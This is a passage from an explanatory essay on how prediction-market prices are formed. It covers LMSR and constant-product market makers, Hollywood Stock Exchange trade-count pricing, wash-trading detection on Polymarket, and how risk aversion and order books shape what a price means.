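The case for market scoring rules depends on traders learning from the price. In the earlier example, five forecasters start at 50%, and each has a separate clue that alone would move them to 70%. The first buys 84.7 shares (with b = 100), which moves the price to 70%. The second infers from the price that someone else had a clue, adds their own, and buys another 84.7 shares, which moves it to 84.5%. After all five have traded, the price is 98.6%, the correct probability given all five clues. The last trader sets the price, but this isn't a defect here because that trader's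 belief already includes everything the others knew.

This works because new evidence and share purchases both add to the log-odds. But traders must know how far their information overlaps. If all five have read the same article and each takes the others' purchases for fresh evidence, they too will drive the price to 98.6%, when 70% was right. Someone running an opinion pool faces the same problem when choosing how much to extremize. In a market, the traders face it instead, and they may or may not know more about one another's sources. Hanson concedes in the 2007 paper that people in conversation converge much less than the theory of ideal reasoners predicts, but he puts more weight on the good record of betting markets.

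### Three sources of error

Even when nobody wants to trade any more, an AMM's price can differ from the price the same people would reach by trading among themselves. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) divides the error of a market's price into parts by placing two intermediate prices between the true probability and the current price. The market-clearing price is the price at which traders would all stop if they dealt only with each other, and the market-maker equilibrium price is the price at which they would all stop if they dealt with the AMM instead.

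| Part of the error | What it measures | What more liquidity (a larger b) does |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Gap between the true probability and the market-clearing price | Nothing |
| Market-maker bias | Gap between the market-clearing price and the market-maker equilibrium price | Increases it, roughly in proportion to b when b is small |
| Convergence error | Gap between the market-maker equilibrium price and the current price | Makes it shrink faster with each trade |

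Sampling error arises because a market has a limited number of traders and their beliefs are noisy. It shrinks as more traders join, but only if their errors are independent and cancel out on average. Dudík and colleagues do not analyze crowds with a shared bias. If everyone has read the same misleading article, neither more traders nor a better AMM will correct the error they share.

Their model shows how the market maker biases the price. Each trader has a fixed tolerance for risk, which works much like a budget. In a yes/no LMSR market, the log-odds of the model's price are an average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by their risk tolerance. The average also includes the AMM, as if it were a forecaster who believed the starting price and had weight b.

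If each of the five forecasters has a risk tolerance of 100, the market-clearing price is 19.0%, the same as the geometric mean of their odds. Adding an AMM with b = 100 and a starting price of 50% raises the equilibrium to 23.0%, while a starting price of 10% lowers it to 17.2%. The traders are the same and have finished trading in both cases, so the difference of almost six points comes from the operator's choice of starting price.

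A smaller b would reduce this bias but increase the convergence error. In the next table, the market starts at 50% and each forecaster trades once, in order from the one at 2% up to the one at 90%.

| Liquidity b | Price after one trade each | Price once nobody wants to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84.7% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 23.0% |
| 500 | 36.8% | 32.6% |

With b = 20, even a cautious trader can move the price most of the way to their own belief, so after five trades the price mainly reflects the last trader's. It would settle near the market-clearing price of 19.0% only after the forecasters had returned to trade many times. With b = 500, the price is within about four points of where it will settle, but it will settle away from the market-clearing price. If the forecasters were risk-neutral and had unlimited money, the price would never settle, because each would move it all the way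 to their own belief.

Dudík and colleagues simulated the trade-off with ten traders and a question with five possible outcomes, one of which had a true probability of 92%. In each round, a randomly chosen trader made their best available trade. The researchers measured error as the distance between the current price and the market-clearing price, which excludes sampling error, and averaged it over 20 random trading sequences. After only a few trades, a larger b gave a smaller error. With more trades, the best b fell, and the error with a small b approached zero.

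They also found that the operator can keep the bias constant by setting b in proportion to the total money traders are willing to spend. In practice, the operator has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade or how much money they will bring. A value of b that suits a question with hundreds of traders will hold the price near its starting point on a question with few traders.

The simulated traders never changed their beliefs, so the results show how the formula distorts a given set of opinions but not how well people learn from a price.

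### Two formulas with one structure

LMSR, a cost-function market maker, charges cash according to how many shares people have bought, while the constant-product rule, a constant-function market maker, exchanges shares against a pool. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2023) proved that every constant-function market maker with a suitably curved function is equivalent to a cost-function market maker, and vice versa. Researchers had long treated the two families as merely similar. *Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers* (2022) and *The Geometry of Constant Function Market Makers* (2023) give similar conversions.

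The key to the proof is that a bundle with one share of each outcome always pays exactly 1, so it is as good as cash. A trader who pays 300 for 375 Yes shares could instead hand over 300 Yes and 300 No shares and take 375 Yes shares back. Once every payment takes this form, a cost function C defines a pool rule that keeps C at the same value. In the other direction, the constant-product rule has the cost function

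C(Y, N) = ½(Y + N + √(4k² + (Y−N)²)),

where Y and N are the numbers of shares people have bought and k is 100 for the pool in the earlier comparison. Before any trade, C is 100. After somebody buys 375 Yes shares, it is ½(375 + 425), or 400, so the buyer pays 300. The slope of C gives a price of 94.1%, exactly as the pool did.

Every such pool therefore contains a proper scoring rule, even if its designers never thought about forecasting. For the constant-product rule, the score of a probability p is −k√((1−p)/p) if the event happens and −k√(p/(1−p)) if it doesn't. This score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the logarithmic score does, which is why moving the price to an extreme costs so much more in a constant-product pool. A trader who wants to maximize average profit and has enough money will still move the price to exactly the probability they believe.

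The theorem pairs each pool rule with its own cost function, so the constant-product rule and LMSR remain different formulas, and a bet of 300 still moves the price to 94.1% under the first and 97.5% under the second. The theorem implies that honesty is the best strategy under every formula for a trader without limits on money or risk, but the published price comes from traders who have such limits.

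The proof also assumes that the AMM charges no fee and that nobody adds liquidity to the pool. With a fee, someone whose belief is only slightly above the price doesn't trade, because the fee would cancel the expected gain. Manifold has charged fees on trades at times, and its users can add liquidity.

Frongillo and colleagues start from a few properties that any reasonable market maker should have. One is path independence, which means a trader gets the same deal whether they place one large order or split it into several smaller ones in a row. One person who spends 300 on Yes therefore produces the same 94.1% price as thirty people who spend 10 each. Readers cannot tell from the price alone whether it reflects one bettor or a crowd, though they could from a list of trades.

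### Why use an automated market maker at all

The main advantage of an automated market maker (AMM) is that it always offers a price at which to trade. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in ordinary markets, where few people come because there is nobody to trade with. An AMM lets the first trader act immediately. Without one, a Manifold question about an obscure AI benchmark would probably produce no information.

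An LMSR market with several outcomes also keeps its prices adding up to 100%, because the price of each outcome is its e^(q/b) divided by the sum of e^(q/b) over all outcomes. Suppose a market on which of three companies will release a model first prices them at 60%, 30% and 10%, and somebody buys shares in the third until it reaches 40%. The other two fall automatically to 40% and 20%, keeping their two-to-one ratio. Three separate yes/no markets would show 60%, 30% and 40%, a total of 130%, until another trader corrected them. Medians of stated forecasts can also fail to add up to 100%, and nobody can earn a profit by correcting them.

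Coherence has a limited effect on accuracy. Dudík and colleagues compared LMSR with separate markets for each outcome, setting the liquidity so that both had the same bias. Neither needed more than about twice as many trades as the other to reach a given accuracy. The comparison assumes that each trader's own probabilities add up to 100%, and the team cites experimental evidence that LMSR may do better when those probabilities don't add up, or when each trader knows about only some of the outcomes. The difference in the operator's risk is clearer. With five outcomes, the operator's worst-case loss is 1.61b under LMSR, but at least 1.73b and possibly twice that under separate markets with the same bias. The gap widens as the number of outcomes grows.

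Somebody has to bear this loss, which is harder when the currency is dollars than when it is mana. Paradigm's *pm-AMM* (2024) observes that most trading in crypto prediction markets goes through order books, even though AMMs dominate other decentralized exchanges. It suggests that existing AMMs suit these markets badly, partly because people who supply the pool are almost certain to lose everything in it by the time the question resolves. As the price approaches 0% or 100%, traders take the winning shares and leave the pool with the worthless ones.

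## Prices set by counting trades

An operator who issues play money can bear losses that would bankrupt a real-money market, so they can use a cruder rule than a scoring formula. One such rule is trade-count pricing, which moves the price up or down by a fixed step. The documented case is the Hollywood Stock Exchange (HSX), an online game in which people trade shares in films for "Hollywood dollars" (H$).

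Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi don't set their figures by counting trades. For AI questions, trade-count pricing is therefore a limiting case, which an automated market maker reaches when every trade is for the same number of shares.

### The virtual specialist

An HSX price is a forecast of revenue, not a probability. A film trading at H$30 is forecast to gross about $30 million, so anyone who expects more has a reason to buy. According to HSX's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a widely released film's shares cash out after its fourth weekend in at least 650 theaters.

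On a traditional stock exchange, a specialist is a firm that fills customers' orders from its own holdings when no other customer will take the other side. HSX gave this job to a program. Keiser and Burns, in *Computer-implemented securities trading system with a virtual specialist function*, describe the version they filed for a patent in 1996. It collects orders for 15 minutes and then changes the price by

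(net buying ÷ lot size) × step

In their example, there are 42,000 buy orders and 30,000 sell orders, the lot size is 5,000 and the step is $0.25. They report a price rise of $0.50. The net 12,000 orders make 2.4 lots, which would give a rise of $0.60, so presumably only the two complete lots count.

The phrase "buy orders" leaves it unclear whether an order for 10,000 shares counts once or 10,000 times, but a later example shows that the formula counts shares. In *Computer-implemented securities trading system with virtual currency and virtual specialist*, Keiser and Burns (2009) imagine a film called "Rambo-17" trading at $67. Traders want to buy 655,000 shares and sell 35,000, so the formula raises the price by $31.

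That rise would take the price to $98, about 65% above the day's opening price. But the exchange stops trading in a stock priced above $20 if its price would move more than 50% in a day, so the published price stays at $67 and no orders go through.

In the version they filed in 1998, Keiser and Burns update the price after each trade instead. The program keeps a running balance of shares bought minus shares sold. When the balance passes a threshold, such as 10,000 shares, the price rises one step and the program subtracts the threshold from the balance.

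Taken literally, this procedure can raise the price when somebody sells. A purchase of 35,000 shares raises the price one step and leaves a balance of 25,000. If the next person sells 1,000 shares, the balance falls to 24,000, which is still above the threshold, so the price rises another step.

In the 1998 design, the program also increases the threshold after a long enough run of price rises, so later buyers need more shares to move the price than earlier buyers did.

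### How accurate HSX has been

Despite these oddities, HSX prices have a good record. David Pennock, a computer scientist who studied them, told Discover that they had a 94% correlation with films' actual box-office earnings. Correlation alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since prices that were always double the true figure would correlate perfectly. But McKenzie (2013), in *Predicting box office with and without markets*, found the exchange accurate overall at predicting the opening weekends of 141 films released in 2007.

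McKenzie's forecasts from HSX were too high for small films and too low for big ones. The pricing rule could contribute. With the 1996 settings, raising a film's price by H$1 takes purchases of 20,000 shares, whether the film starts at H$1 or H$100. At the new price, those shares cost H$40,000 in the first case and about H$2 million in the second. But the bias was larger in the Derby, a prediction game without a market, so much of it probably comes from the forecasters themselves.

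Real money did not produce clearly better forecasts. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2003) ran their own markets on new films and found that the markets predicted only as well as the public HSX prices. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) reports no significant difference between HSX and the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 19 films.

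One argument for play money is that it ends up with the people who forecast well. That helps only if the pricing rule counts shares rather than trades, because a successful trader can then move the price further than a beginner can.

### Counting shares and counting people

A rule that counts shares can reward honesty as well as the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) does. Suppose a probability rises by one point for each share that somebody buys, and the buyer pays the average of the prices before and after. Moving it from p₀ to p₁ then earns

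50 × [(1−p₀)² − (1−p₁)²] if the event happens, and

50 × [p₀² − p₁²] if it does not.

A trader's profit is 50 times the reduction in squared error, which the Brier score averages. For example, raising the price from 50% to 60% takes ten shares and costs 5.50, so the buyer gains 4.50 if the event happens and loses 5.50 if it doesn't. A trader with enough money does best by moving the price all the way to their own belief.

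The rule loses information when each trade is for a single share. A buyer who believes 90% then has the same effect as one who believes 51%. LMSR becomes a rule of this kind too. If it starts at 50% and everybody trades one share at a time, its price is

1 / (1 + e^(−(buys − sells)/b))

and depends on nothing except the count. With b = 25, the first purchase moves the price from 50% to 51%, as under the one-point rule. The steps then get smaller toward the ends, so the price never reaches 0% or 100%. The one-point rule would reach 0% after 50 net sales and needs a floor.

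Suppose the five forecasters, who believe 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%, trade one share at a time in random order. Each buys when the price is below their belief and sells when it is above. The price starts at 50% and moves one point per trade.

While the price is above 40%, four of the five forecasters sell and one buys, so five trades lower the price by three points on average. It reaches 40% after about 17 trades. The forecaster at 40% then becomes a buyer, leaving three sellers and two buyers, so five trades lower the price by only one point on average. The price takes another 150 trades to fall the remaining 30 points to 10%.

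The price thus drifts to 10%, the median, because that is where buyers and sellers balance, but it takes about 170 trades to get there. The table gives the average path, ignoring random fluctuations:

| Trades so far | One point per trade | LMSR, b = 25, one share per trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 35% | 36% |
| 100 | 23% | 26% |
| 170 | 10% | 16% |
| 240 | 10% | 10% |

After 40 trades, about eight per forecaster, the published figure is still 35%, more than three times the median. Most of that figure is left over from the starting price, but a reader might take it for real uncertainty.

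If the forecasters keep trading in random order, the price continues to fluctuate after it reaches the median and is between 7% and 13% about four-fifths of the time. A larger step would get it to the median sooner but make the fluctuations wider.

### Trades that ignore the price

The drift to the median depends on people selling when the price is too high. Suppose that promoters of an AI company also trade on the question and buy one share at a time, whatever the price. The figure then settles at a level that depends on how often they buy:

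| Promoters' purchases for every five trades by the forecasters | Where the price settles |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one | 10% |
| Between one and three | 40% |
| Between three and five | 90% |
| More than five | At the ceiling |

The rule effectively counts each promoter as a forecaster who puts the probability at 100%, so the price moves to the median of the enlarged crowd even though none of the five forecasters has changed their mind. A forecaster who could trade any number of shares could undo a run of promotional purchases with a single large order, but a limit of one share per trade prevents this.

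Momentum traders make the price unstable by buying when it has been rising and selling when it has been falling. If they account for a quarter of all trades, a rise that starts at 10% tends to continue until the price is near 40%, because every 20 trades include 11 purchases (five by momentum traders and six by the forecasters) and nine sales. Similarly, a fall from 10% tends to continue to about 5%.

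An exchange may run its own trading bots. The 1998 Hollywood Stock Exchange (HSX) patent describes "ghost" trades, which the system places at set intervals to add activity to quiet stocks and to make changes in its settings take effect faster. A random number decides whether each trade is a purchase or a sale, and the administrator sets the probability of a purchase. Setting it well above one half would raise prices even if no trader's beliefs had changed.

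### Wash trading on Polymarket

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can estimate how many don't reflect a belief about the outcome. In a wash trade, people trade with themselves or an accomplice, which adds to the recorded volume without changing anyone's real position. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two wallets (trading accounts), MAY175 and MAY176, that passed the same 7,291 No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour at 98.3 cents a share.

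The likely motive was a crypto token that traders expected Polymarket to issue and hand out according to past activity. At the time, Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities, so one person could cheaply trade through many wallets. Fortune (2025) noted that the researchers did not suggest Polymarket was responsible.

Their method starts from the fact that wash traders rarely hold a position for long, because they want to reuse the money. Each wallet gets an initial score between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading volume in markets where it took a position and later closed at least 99.5% of it. Honest market makers also close positions all the time, so the method then looks at whom each wallet trades with. It repeatedly replaces a wallet's score with

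½ × (its initial score + the average score of its trading partners)

where the average gives more weight to partners with whom the wallet trades more.

Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. If a market maker also always closes, but its customers all hold their shares until the question resolves and trade with nobody else, the market maker's score falls to 2/3 and the customers' scores rise to 1/3. The method flags a trade only if both wallets score above a cutoff, which it sets between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market so that flagged wallets trade as little as possible with the rest. If no cutoff separates the two groups well enough, it flags nothing.

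Sirolly and colleagues applied this method to all trades from November 2022 to October 2025 and flagged 24% of the shares traded. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, they flagged 45% of the shares traded in sports markets and 3% in crypto markets. More than 90% of markets had no flagged trades.

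The most striking case is a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election. It ranked fifth on the platform by shares traded, with 326.5 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of them. The shares were so cheap that total trading came to only $2.6 million.

Nobody knows the true figure, and the method can miss wash trading. It did not flag one wallet that sold 12,000 shares and bought them back 280 times within a few hours, each time with three new partner wallets. It also flagged nothing in the main markets on the 2024 US presidential election, where the research firm Chaos Labs put the share of wash trading at about a third. The decline in mid-2025 may partly reflect wash traders changing their habits.

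Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, found much lower wash shares in 600 markets in February and March 2026, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 22%. These figures are a lower bound because Dubach counted only wash trades directly visible in the records. They also come from a later period, so they don't contradict the Columbia team's estimate.

Wash trades need not move the price, since the purchase and sale cancel out. They mainly distort volume, which people often read as a sign of how many traders a price reflects. Polymarket's home page also ranks markets by 24-hour volume by default, so wash trading can draw attention to a question.

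Buys minus sells would be hard to calculate for Polymarket. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the count must go by which of them initiated the trade. Dubach found that guesses about the initiator from the public order-book feed matched the blockchain record only about 59% of the time, while random guessing would match 50%.

Researchers now filter out suspicious trades before they analyze prices. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) drops purchases by any buyer whose trading is too concentrated among a few partners. It measures concentration by squaring each partner's share of the buyer's volume and adding the squares. The limit is 0.5, which a buyer reaches by splitting its trading equally between two partners.

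Trading volume is still related to accuracy. Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, ranked 679 large Polymarket markets by dollars, trades and wallets. A week before resolution, the price was within 25 points of the outcome (0% or 100%) in 152 of the 171 busiest markets (89%) and in 363 of the other 508 (71%).

Easier questions may explain part of this gap, because a correct forecast of 60% fails the test whatever the outcome. The 19 busy markets that failed accounted for 22% of all the money traded. Most of that money was on the 2024 US presidential election, where Donald Trump's price a week before the vote was 67%.

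Mancino and colleagues also found that no single wallet dominated the busy markets, which they read as broad participation. But some of the clusters the Columbia team identified contained tens of thousands of wallets, and a cluster of that size would look like a broad crowd by the same test.

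## What a market price equals when traders disagree

On an order book such as Polymarket's or Kalshi's, the price settles where traders want to buy as many Yes shares as No shares, rather than being set by a formula. It therefore depends on how much money each trader is willing to bet when they disagree with the price. Economists have modeled this in two main ways, which give different prices for the same beliefs.

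### Traders who bet everything

The economist Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analyzed traders who are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. Each has a fixed budget and is too small to move the price alone. Such a person spends the whole budget on Yes if the price is below their belief, and on No if it is above. A Yes share and a No share together cost $1, so at a price of p, the Yes buyers must supply a fraction p of all the money. If budgets are equal, the price therefore satisfies

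p = the share of traders who put the probability above p

Suppose the five forecasters, who believe 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%, have $100 each. At a price of 30%, two of them want Yes, and their $200 would buy 667 shares. The other three want No, but their $300 would buy only 429 shares, so the price rises. At 50%, only one of the five wants Yes, so the price falls. The two sides balance at 40%, where the forecaster who believes 40% is indifferent and can take the Yes side. Two people then buy 500 Yes shares for $200, and three buy 500 No shares for $300. The price is 40%, although the mean belief is 29.4% and the median is 10%.

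Only the side of the price on which each person falls matters. If the forecaster at 90% moved to 41%, the mean would drop to 19.6% and the price would stay at 40%. Someone who sees only the 40% can work out the limits on the mean. It is highest if the 40% of traders above the price are all certain of the event and the rest are just below 40%, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64%. It is lowest if the 40% are just above the price and the rest are at zero, which gives 16%. In general, the mean lies between p² and 2p − p²:

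| Price | Lowest possible mean belief | Highest possible mean belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 40% | 16% | 64% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |

Manski notes that prices near 0 or 1 are very informative about the mean. The limits on the mean are close in percentage points at such prices, but at a price of 5% the upper limit is 39 times the lower. That ratio may matter more than the difference in percentage points to a reader deciding how seriously to take an unlikely but dangerous event.

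The model also implies that at a price of 70%, 70% of the traders think the price is too low. If traders' budgets differ, those who think the price is too low hold 70% of the money instead.

Manski shows that when traders learn from the price, the price doesn't change as long as their beliefs move toward it without crossing it. If each of the five forecasters moved halfway to 40%, the mean would rise to 34.7%, narrowing the gap between mean and price, but the price would still be 40%.

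### Traders who bet according to their edge

A risk-neutral forecaster who thinks Yes has a 40% chance would stake all $100 on it at 39 cents, for an average gain of $2.56. Few people bet like that. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) and *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004), both replies to the 2004 draft of Manski's paper, let traders choose how much to bet.

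The simplest case is logarithmic utility, under which people value each doubling of their wealth equally and never risk losing everything. Someone with wealth w and belief q chooses the number x of Yes shares that maximizes

q ln(w + x(1−p)) + (1−q) ln(w − xp)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w(q − p) / (p(1−p))

A negative x means buying No. Since every Yes share needs a matching No share, the x values of all traders add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone, so it drops out, and the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. With equal wealth, the five forecasters' price is 29.4%, the mean of their beliefs.

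At a price of 29.4 cents, the forecaster at 90% spends $86 of their $100 on Yes, while the one at 40%, who sees only a small advantage, spends $15. The other three spend $93, $83 and $66 on No. In Manski's model, the forecaster at 40% bets as much as the one at 90%, which raises the price to 40%.

The price depends on how much money each trader has as well as on what each believes. If the forecaster at 90% had half of all the money and the others had an eighth each, the price would be 52.1%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that such weights may improve accuracy if people who judge well become richer over time. But a reader who sees only the 52% price cannot tell whether most traders believe something close to 52% or, as in this example, none do.

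Both models belong to one family, in which a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, measures how cautious traders are. It is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for logarithmic utility. Applying the family's demand formula to the five forecasters, with equal wealth, gives these prices:

| Relative risk aversion | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 30.6% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 29.4% |
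| 1.5 | 28.2% |
| 5 | 23.1% |
| 20 | 20.1% |

As traders become more cautious, the price approaches 19.0%, the probability given by the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. Very cautious traders make small bets proportional to the difference between their log-odds and the price's, so their bets cancel out when the price's log-odds equal the average of theirs.

Gjerstad puts typical estimates of relative risk aversion between 0.5 and 1.5. In that range, the price stays within about a point of the mean belief, even for a group as divided as this one. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found similarly small gaps in simulations where beliefs were spread evenly over 10 points. Doubling the spread widened the gaps, which were largest near 0 and 1.

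Gjerstad also proved that, when beliefs are symmetric around their mean, traders somewhat less cautious than logarithmic traders push the price from the mean belief toward 50%, and more cautious traders push it away from 50%. A price of 5% could therefore overstate or understate the mean belief, and readers can't tell which from the price alone.

### Evidence on how people bet

Deciding between the models requires data on beliefs and prices for the same events. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared prices on a real-money exchange with forecasts from Probability Football, a free contest in which an average of 1,320 players gave a probability for each game of American professional football over four seasons. The contest used a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest answers. Prices were generally close to the players' mean or median forecast, and where they differed, the prices tended to be further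 from 50%. A risk aversion of about 5 fitted the data best.

A University of Michigan survey asked people for the chance that a diversified stock fund would gain at least 10% in a year. The mean answer was 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Prices of stock options implied a risk aversion of 1 or 2.

Both results are indirect evidence against Manski's assumption that traders are risk-neutral. The contest's players and the survey's respondents were not the people who set the prices, so a difference between the groups could be mistaken for a difference in caution. The team also dropped the roughly 40% of football contestants who had answered 0 or 100% in at least a tenth of their games, but reports that this made little difference to the overall result.

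In another test, on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, the market price for George W. Bush's re-election was 55 cents, and polls suggested that 62% of the public thought he was the more likely winner. Under a range of assumptions about preferences and the shape of the distribution of beliefs, the mean belief that fits both figures lies between 54% and 59%. This is an easy case, however, because the models barely differ near 50%.

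Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's model a worst case. In the final version of his paper, Manski accepts the logarithmic result and concludes that price depends jointly on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. So the remaining disagreement is about how people bet, which can differ between platforms. In 2016, for example, the US exchange PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. Traders who wanted to bet more had to stop there, however much they disagreed with the price. If most traders had reached that limit, the market would have worked much as Manski describes.

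### Whether the mean belief is the right target

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected that nobody had claimed the price was the mean belief, only that it predicted events well, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine people's information. This is a fair defense of markets as predictors, but it doesn't justify quoting a price as what forecasters believe.

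A price that equals the mean belief is not necessarily a good forecast. A market of logarithmic traders who ignore one another is a linear pool, so unless the traders always agree, its prices are miscalibrated even if every trader is calibrated.

Trading records from Kalshi show how far a market price can be from a poll of its traders. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied $338 million of purchases in Kalshi's election markets in the month before the 2024 US vote. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, but the price favored Donald Trump. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home area.

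Kalshi and three other markets without PredictIt's cap had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 on the national race, PredictIt scored 0.219, and three models based on polls scored 0.241 to 0.252. These are daily scores on a single race that Trump won, so any forecaster who leaned toward him would have done well. The state and Senate contests add some evidence, but their outcomes were related. The trading records show more about whose money set the price than about how accurate such prices usually are.

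### Automated market makers as opinion pools

With an automated market maker (AMM), the price depends on the order of trades as well as on traders' beliefs and caution. Chakraborty and Das showed in 2015 that a market scoring rule acts as an opinion pool when traders are risk-averse. Each trade mixes the trader's belief into the current price, using a formula that depends on the trader's preferences.

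The mixture is simplest under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with traders who have exponential utility, which means that their caution doesn't depend on their wealth. If a trader has risk tolerance t and no shares yet, the new price is given by

new log-odds = (b × old log-odds + t × trader's log-odds) / (b + t)

where b is the market's liquidity. If b and t are both 100, each new trader moves the log-odds halfway to their own.

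After the five forecasters have each traded once, the last one's belief has half the weight, the one before has a quarter, and so on back to the starting price, which has 1/32. In the earlier example, trading from the lowest belief to the highest moved the price from 50% to 60.3%, but the opposite order moves it from 50% to 5.1%. The market in effect pools the forecasters' log-odds, with weights that favor recent forecasts much more steeply than Metaculus's do.

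*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) analyzes what happens when traders trade repeatedly. Those who already own Yes shares have less reason to buy more, so their later trades shrink. The paper proves that the price converges and that, with exponential utility, the order of trades doesn't affect the final price. In either order, the five forecasters' price settles at 23.0%, the equilibrium in which the AMM counts as one more forecaster.

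The proof requires every trader to keep returning to the market. If someone bets once and never comes back, the others still settle on a price, but the absent trader might want to trade at that price. The published figure then depends partly on when that trader visited.

The starting price matters less as the number of traders grows. With five traders, changing it from 50% to 10% lowers the final price by almost six points. With a hundred traders who hold the same mix of beliefs, the starting price has a weight of 1/101, and the same change lowers the final price by about 0.3 points.

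When traders' caution depends on their wealth, trading order can permanently affect the price, because early trades change how much money people have for later ones. Yu and colleagues simulated two traders and three possible outcomes. When the traders had equal wealth and moderate caution, the first outcome's final price was 40.4% whoever went first. When they were less cautious and one was 50% richer, it was 44.5% or 48.0%, depending on who started. The team also proved that this effect disappears in a large crowd that trades in random order, if the traders' beliefs and wealth are independent draws from the same distribution.

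The platform chooses between an arithmetic and a geometric mean in an opinion pool, but in a market the traders' attitudes to risk influence which mean the price reflects. The platform usually doesn't know these attitudes and may not be able to infer them from prices alone. In the formula above, only the ratio of b to t matters, so a small price movement could come from a cautious trader or a deep market. Hassoun therefore uses the movement of log-odds on Polymarket to estimate a single quantity that combines liquidity and risk tolerance.

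### Reading an order book

An order book has no formula for combining beliefs, so its displayed probability depends on which offers are standing. In the earlier example, the bid was 34 cents, the ask was 40 and the displayed probability was 37%. Anyone who was watching, had money to spend and was confident that the probability was well above 40% would buy at 40 cents, and anyone in the same position who was confident that it was well below 34% would sell at 34. So the traders still able to act probably believe something between about 34% and 40%, allowing for fees and caution. The others, including those who have already spent their budgets, may believe anything.

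When the spread is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket shows the last traded price. That price supports only the weaker conclusion that two people once agreed to trade at it. Both may have changed their minds since.

The spread also need not measure disagreement. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) model professional traders, called makers, who post offers before news arrives. If the news will move an event's probability from 50% to either 40% or 60%, a maker who asks 55 cents risks selling informed buyers shares that are about to be worth 60. To avoid such losses, the maker must ask at least 60 cents and bid at most 40. In the model, informed traders never use the order book, and its midpoint stays at 50% after the news.

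The team found a pattern consistent with this in one day of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin markets. The 407 accounts that regularly made offers earned 91% of their profit when the questions resolved and 9% from buying and selling beforehand. The team takes this as a sign that these accounts' offers were outside the range that prices would reach after news. But in the model, unlike in real markets, traders can't change their offers when news arrives, and five-minute bets on Bitcoin are unlike questions that stay open for months.

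### Reconstructing the hidden beliefs

Because moderate beliefs often go unobserved, the visible orders in a thin market can cluster on both sides of the price and leave a gap in the middle, where most people's beliefs may lie. Averaging the visible orders would wrongly treat the crowd as split into two groups.

Hassoun tries to infer the missing beliefs from the observed order book and price. The method assumes that all beliefs, visible and hidden, follow a distribution with a simple mathematical form, and that a belief is less likely to appear as an order the closer it is to the midpoint. It simulates the order books and prices that different distributions would produce and looks for the distributions that reproduce the observed ones.

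The beliefs inferred from an order book depend heavily on the visibility rule, meaning how often people with each belief post orders. As a simplified example, suppose a book has eight orders between 20% and 30%, one between 30% and 40%, one between 40% and 50%, and eight between 50% and 60%. If people in the outer two ranges post orders 80% of the time and people in the middle two post 10% of the time, there are about ten people in each range. If people in the middle post only 5% of the time, there are about 20 in each middle range, and most of the crowd is between 30% and 50%. Both assumptions fit the visible orders equally well.

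Hassoun applied the method to Polymarket's order book during a basketball game between the New York Knicks and the Boston Celtics in May 2025, tracking the estimated mean belief as the score changed. The estimated beliefs were more dispersed when the spread was wider, and their distribution was lopsided when there were more orders on one side. A maker who widens the spread before expected news could make beliefs appear more dispersed without anyone changing their mind. A stronger test would need a market whose traders also stated their beliefs, as the football contest's players did.

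### Three or more outcomes

An event with several possible outcomes usually has a separate Yes/No order book for each. Zang and colleagues argue that these books do not determine the overall level of the displayed probabilities, even when market makers compete.

Suppose three companies might be the first to release a certain kind of model, and the books look like this:

| | Bid | Ask | Displayed | Displayed if every offer rises by 5 cents |
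|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 55 | 65 | 60% | 65% |
| Company B | 25 | 35 | 30% | 35% |
| Company C | 5 | 15 | 10% | 15% |

Somebody who thinks A's chances are underrated compared with B's can buy A and sell B at a net cost of 65 − 25 = 40 cents. If the makers raise every bid and ask by 5 cents, the trade still costs 70 − 30 = 40 cents, and every other pair also costs the same as before. If people trade only in pairs, nobody's costs or profits change, but the displayed probabilities add up to 115% instead of 100%. The team proved that competition between makers fixes the cost of switching from one outcome to another but lets all prices shift together within limits.

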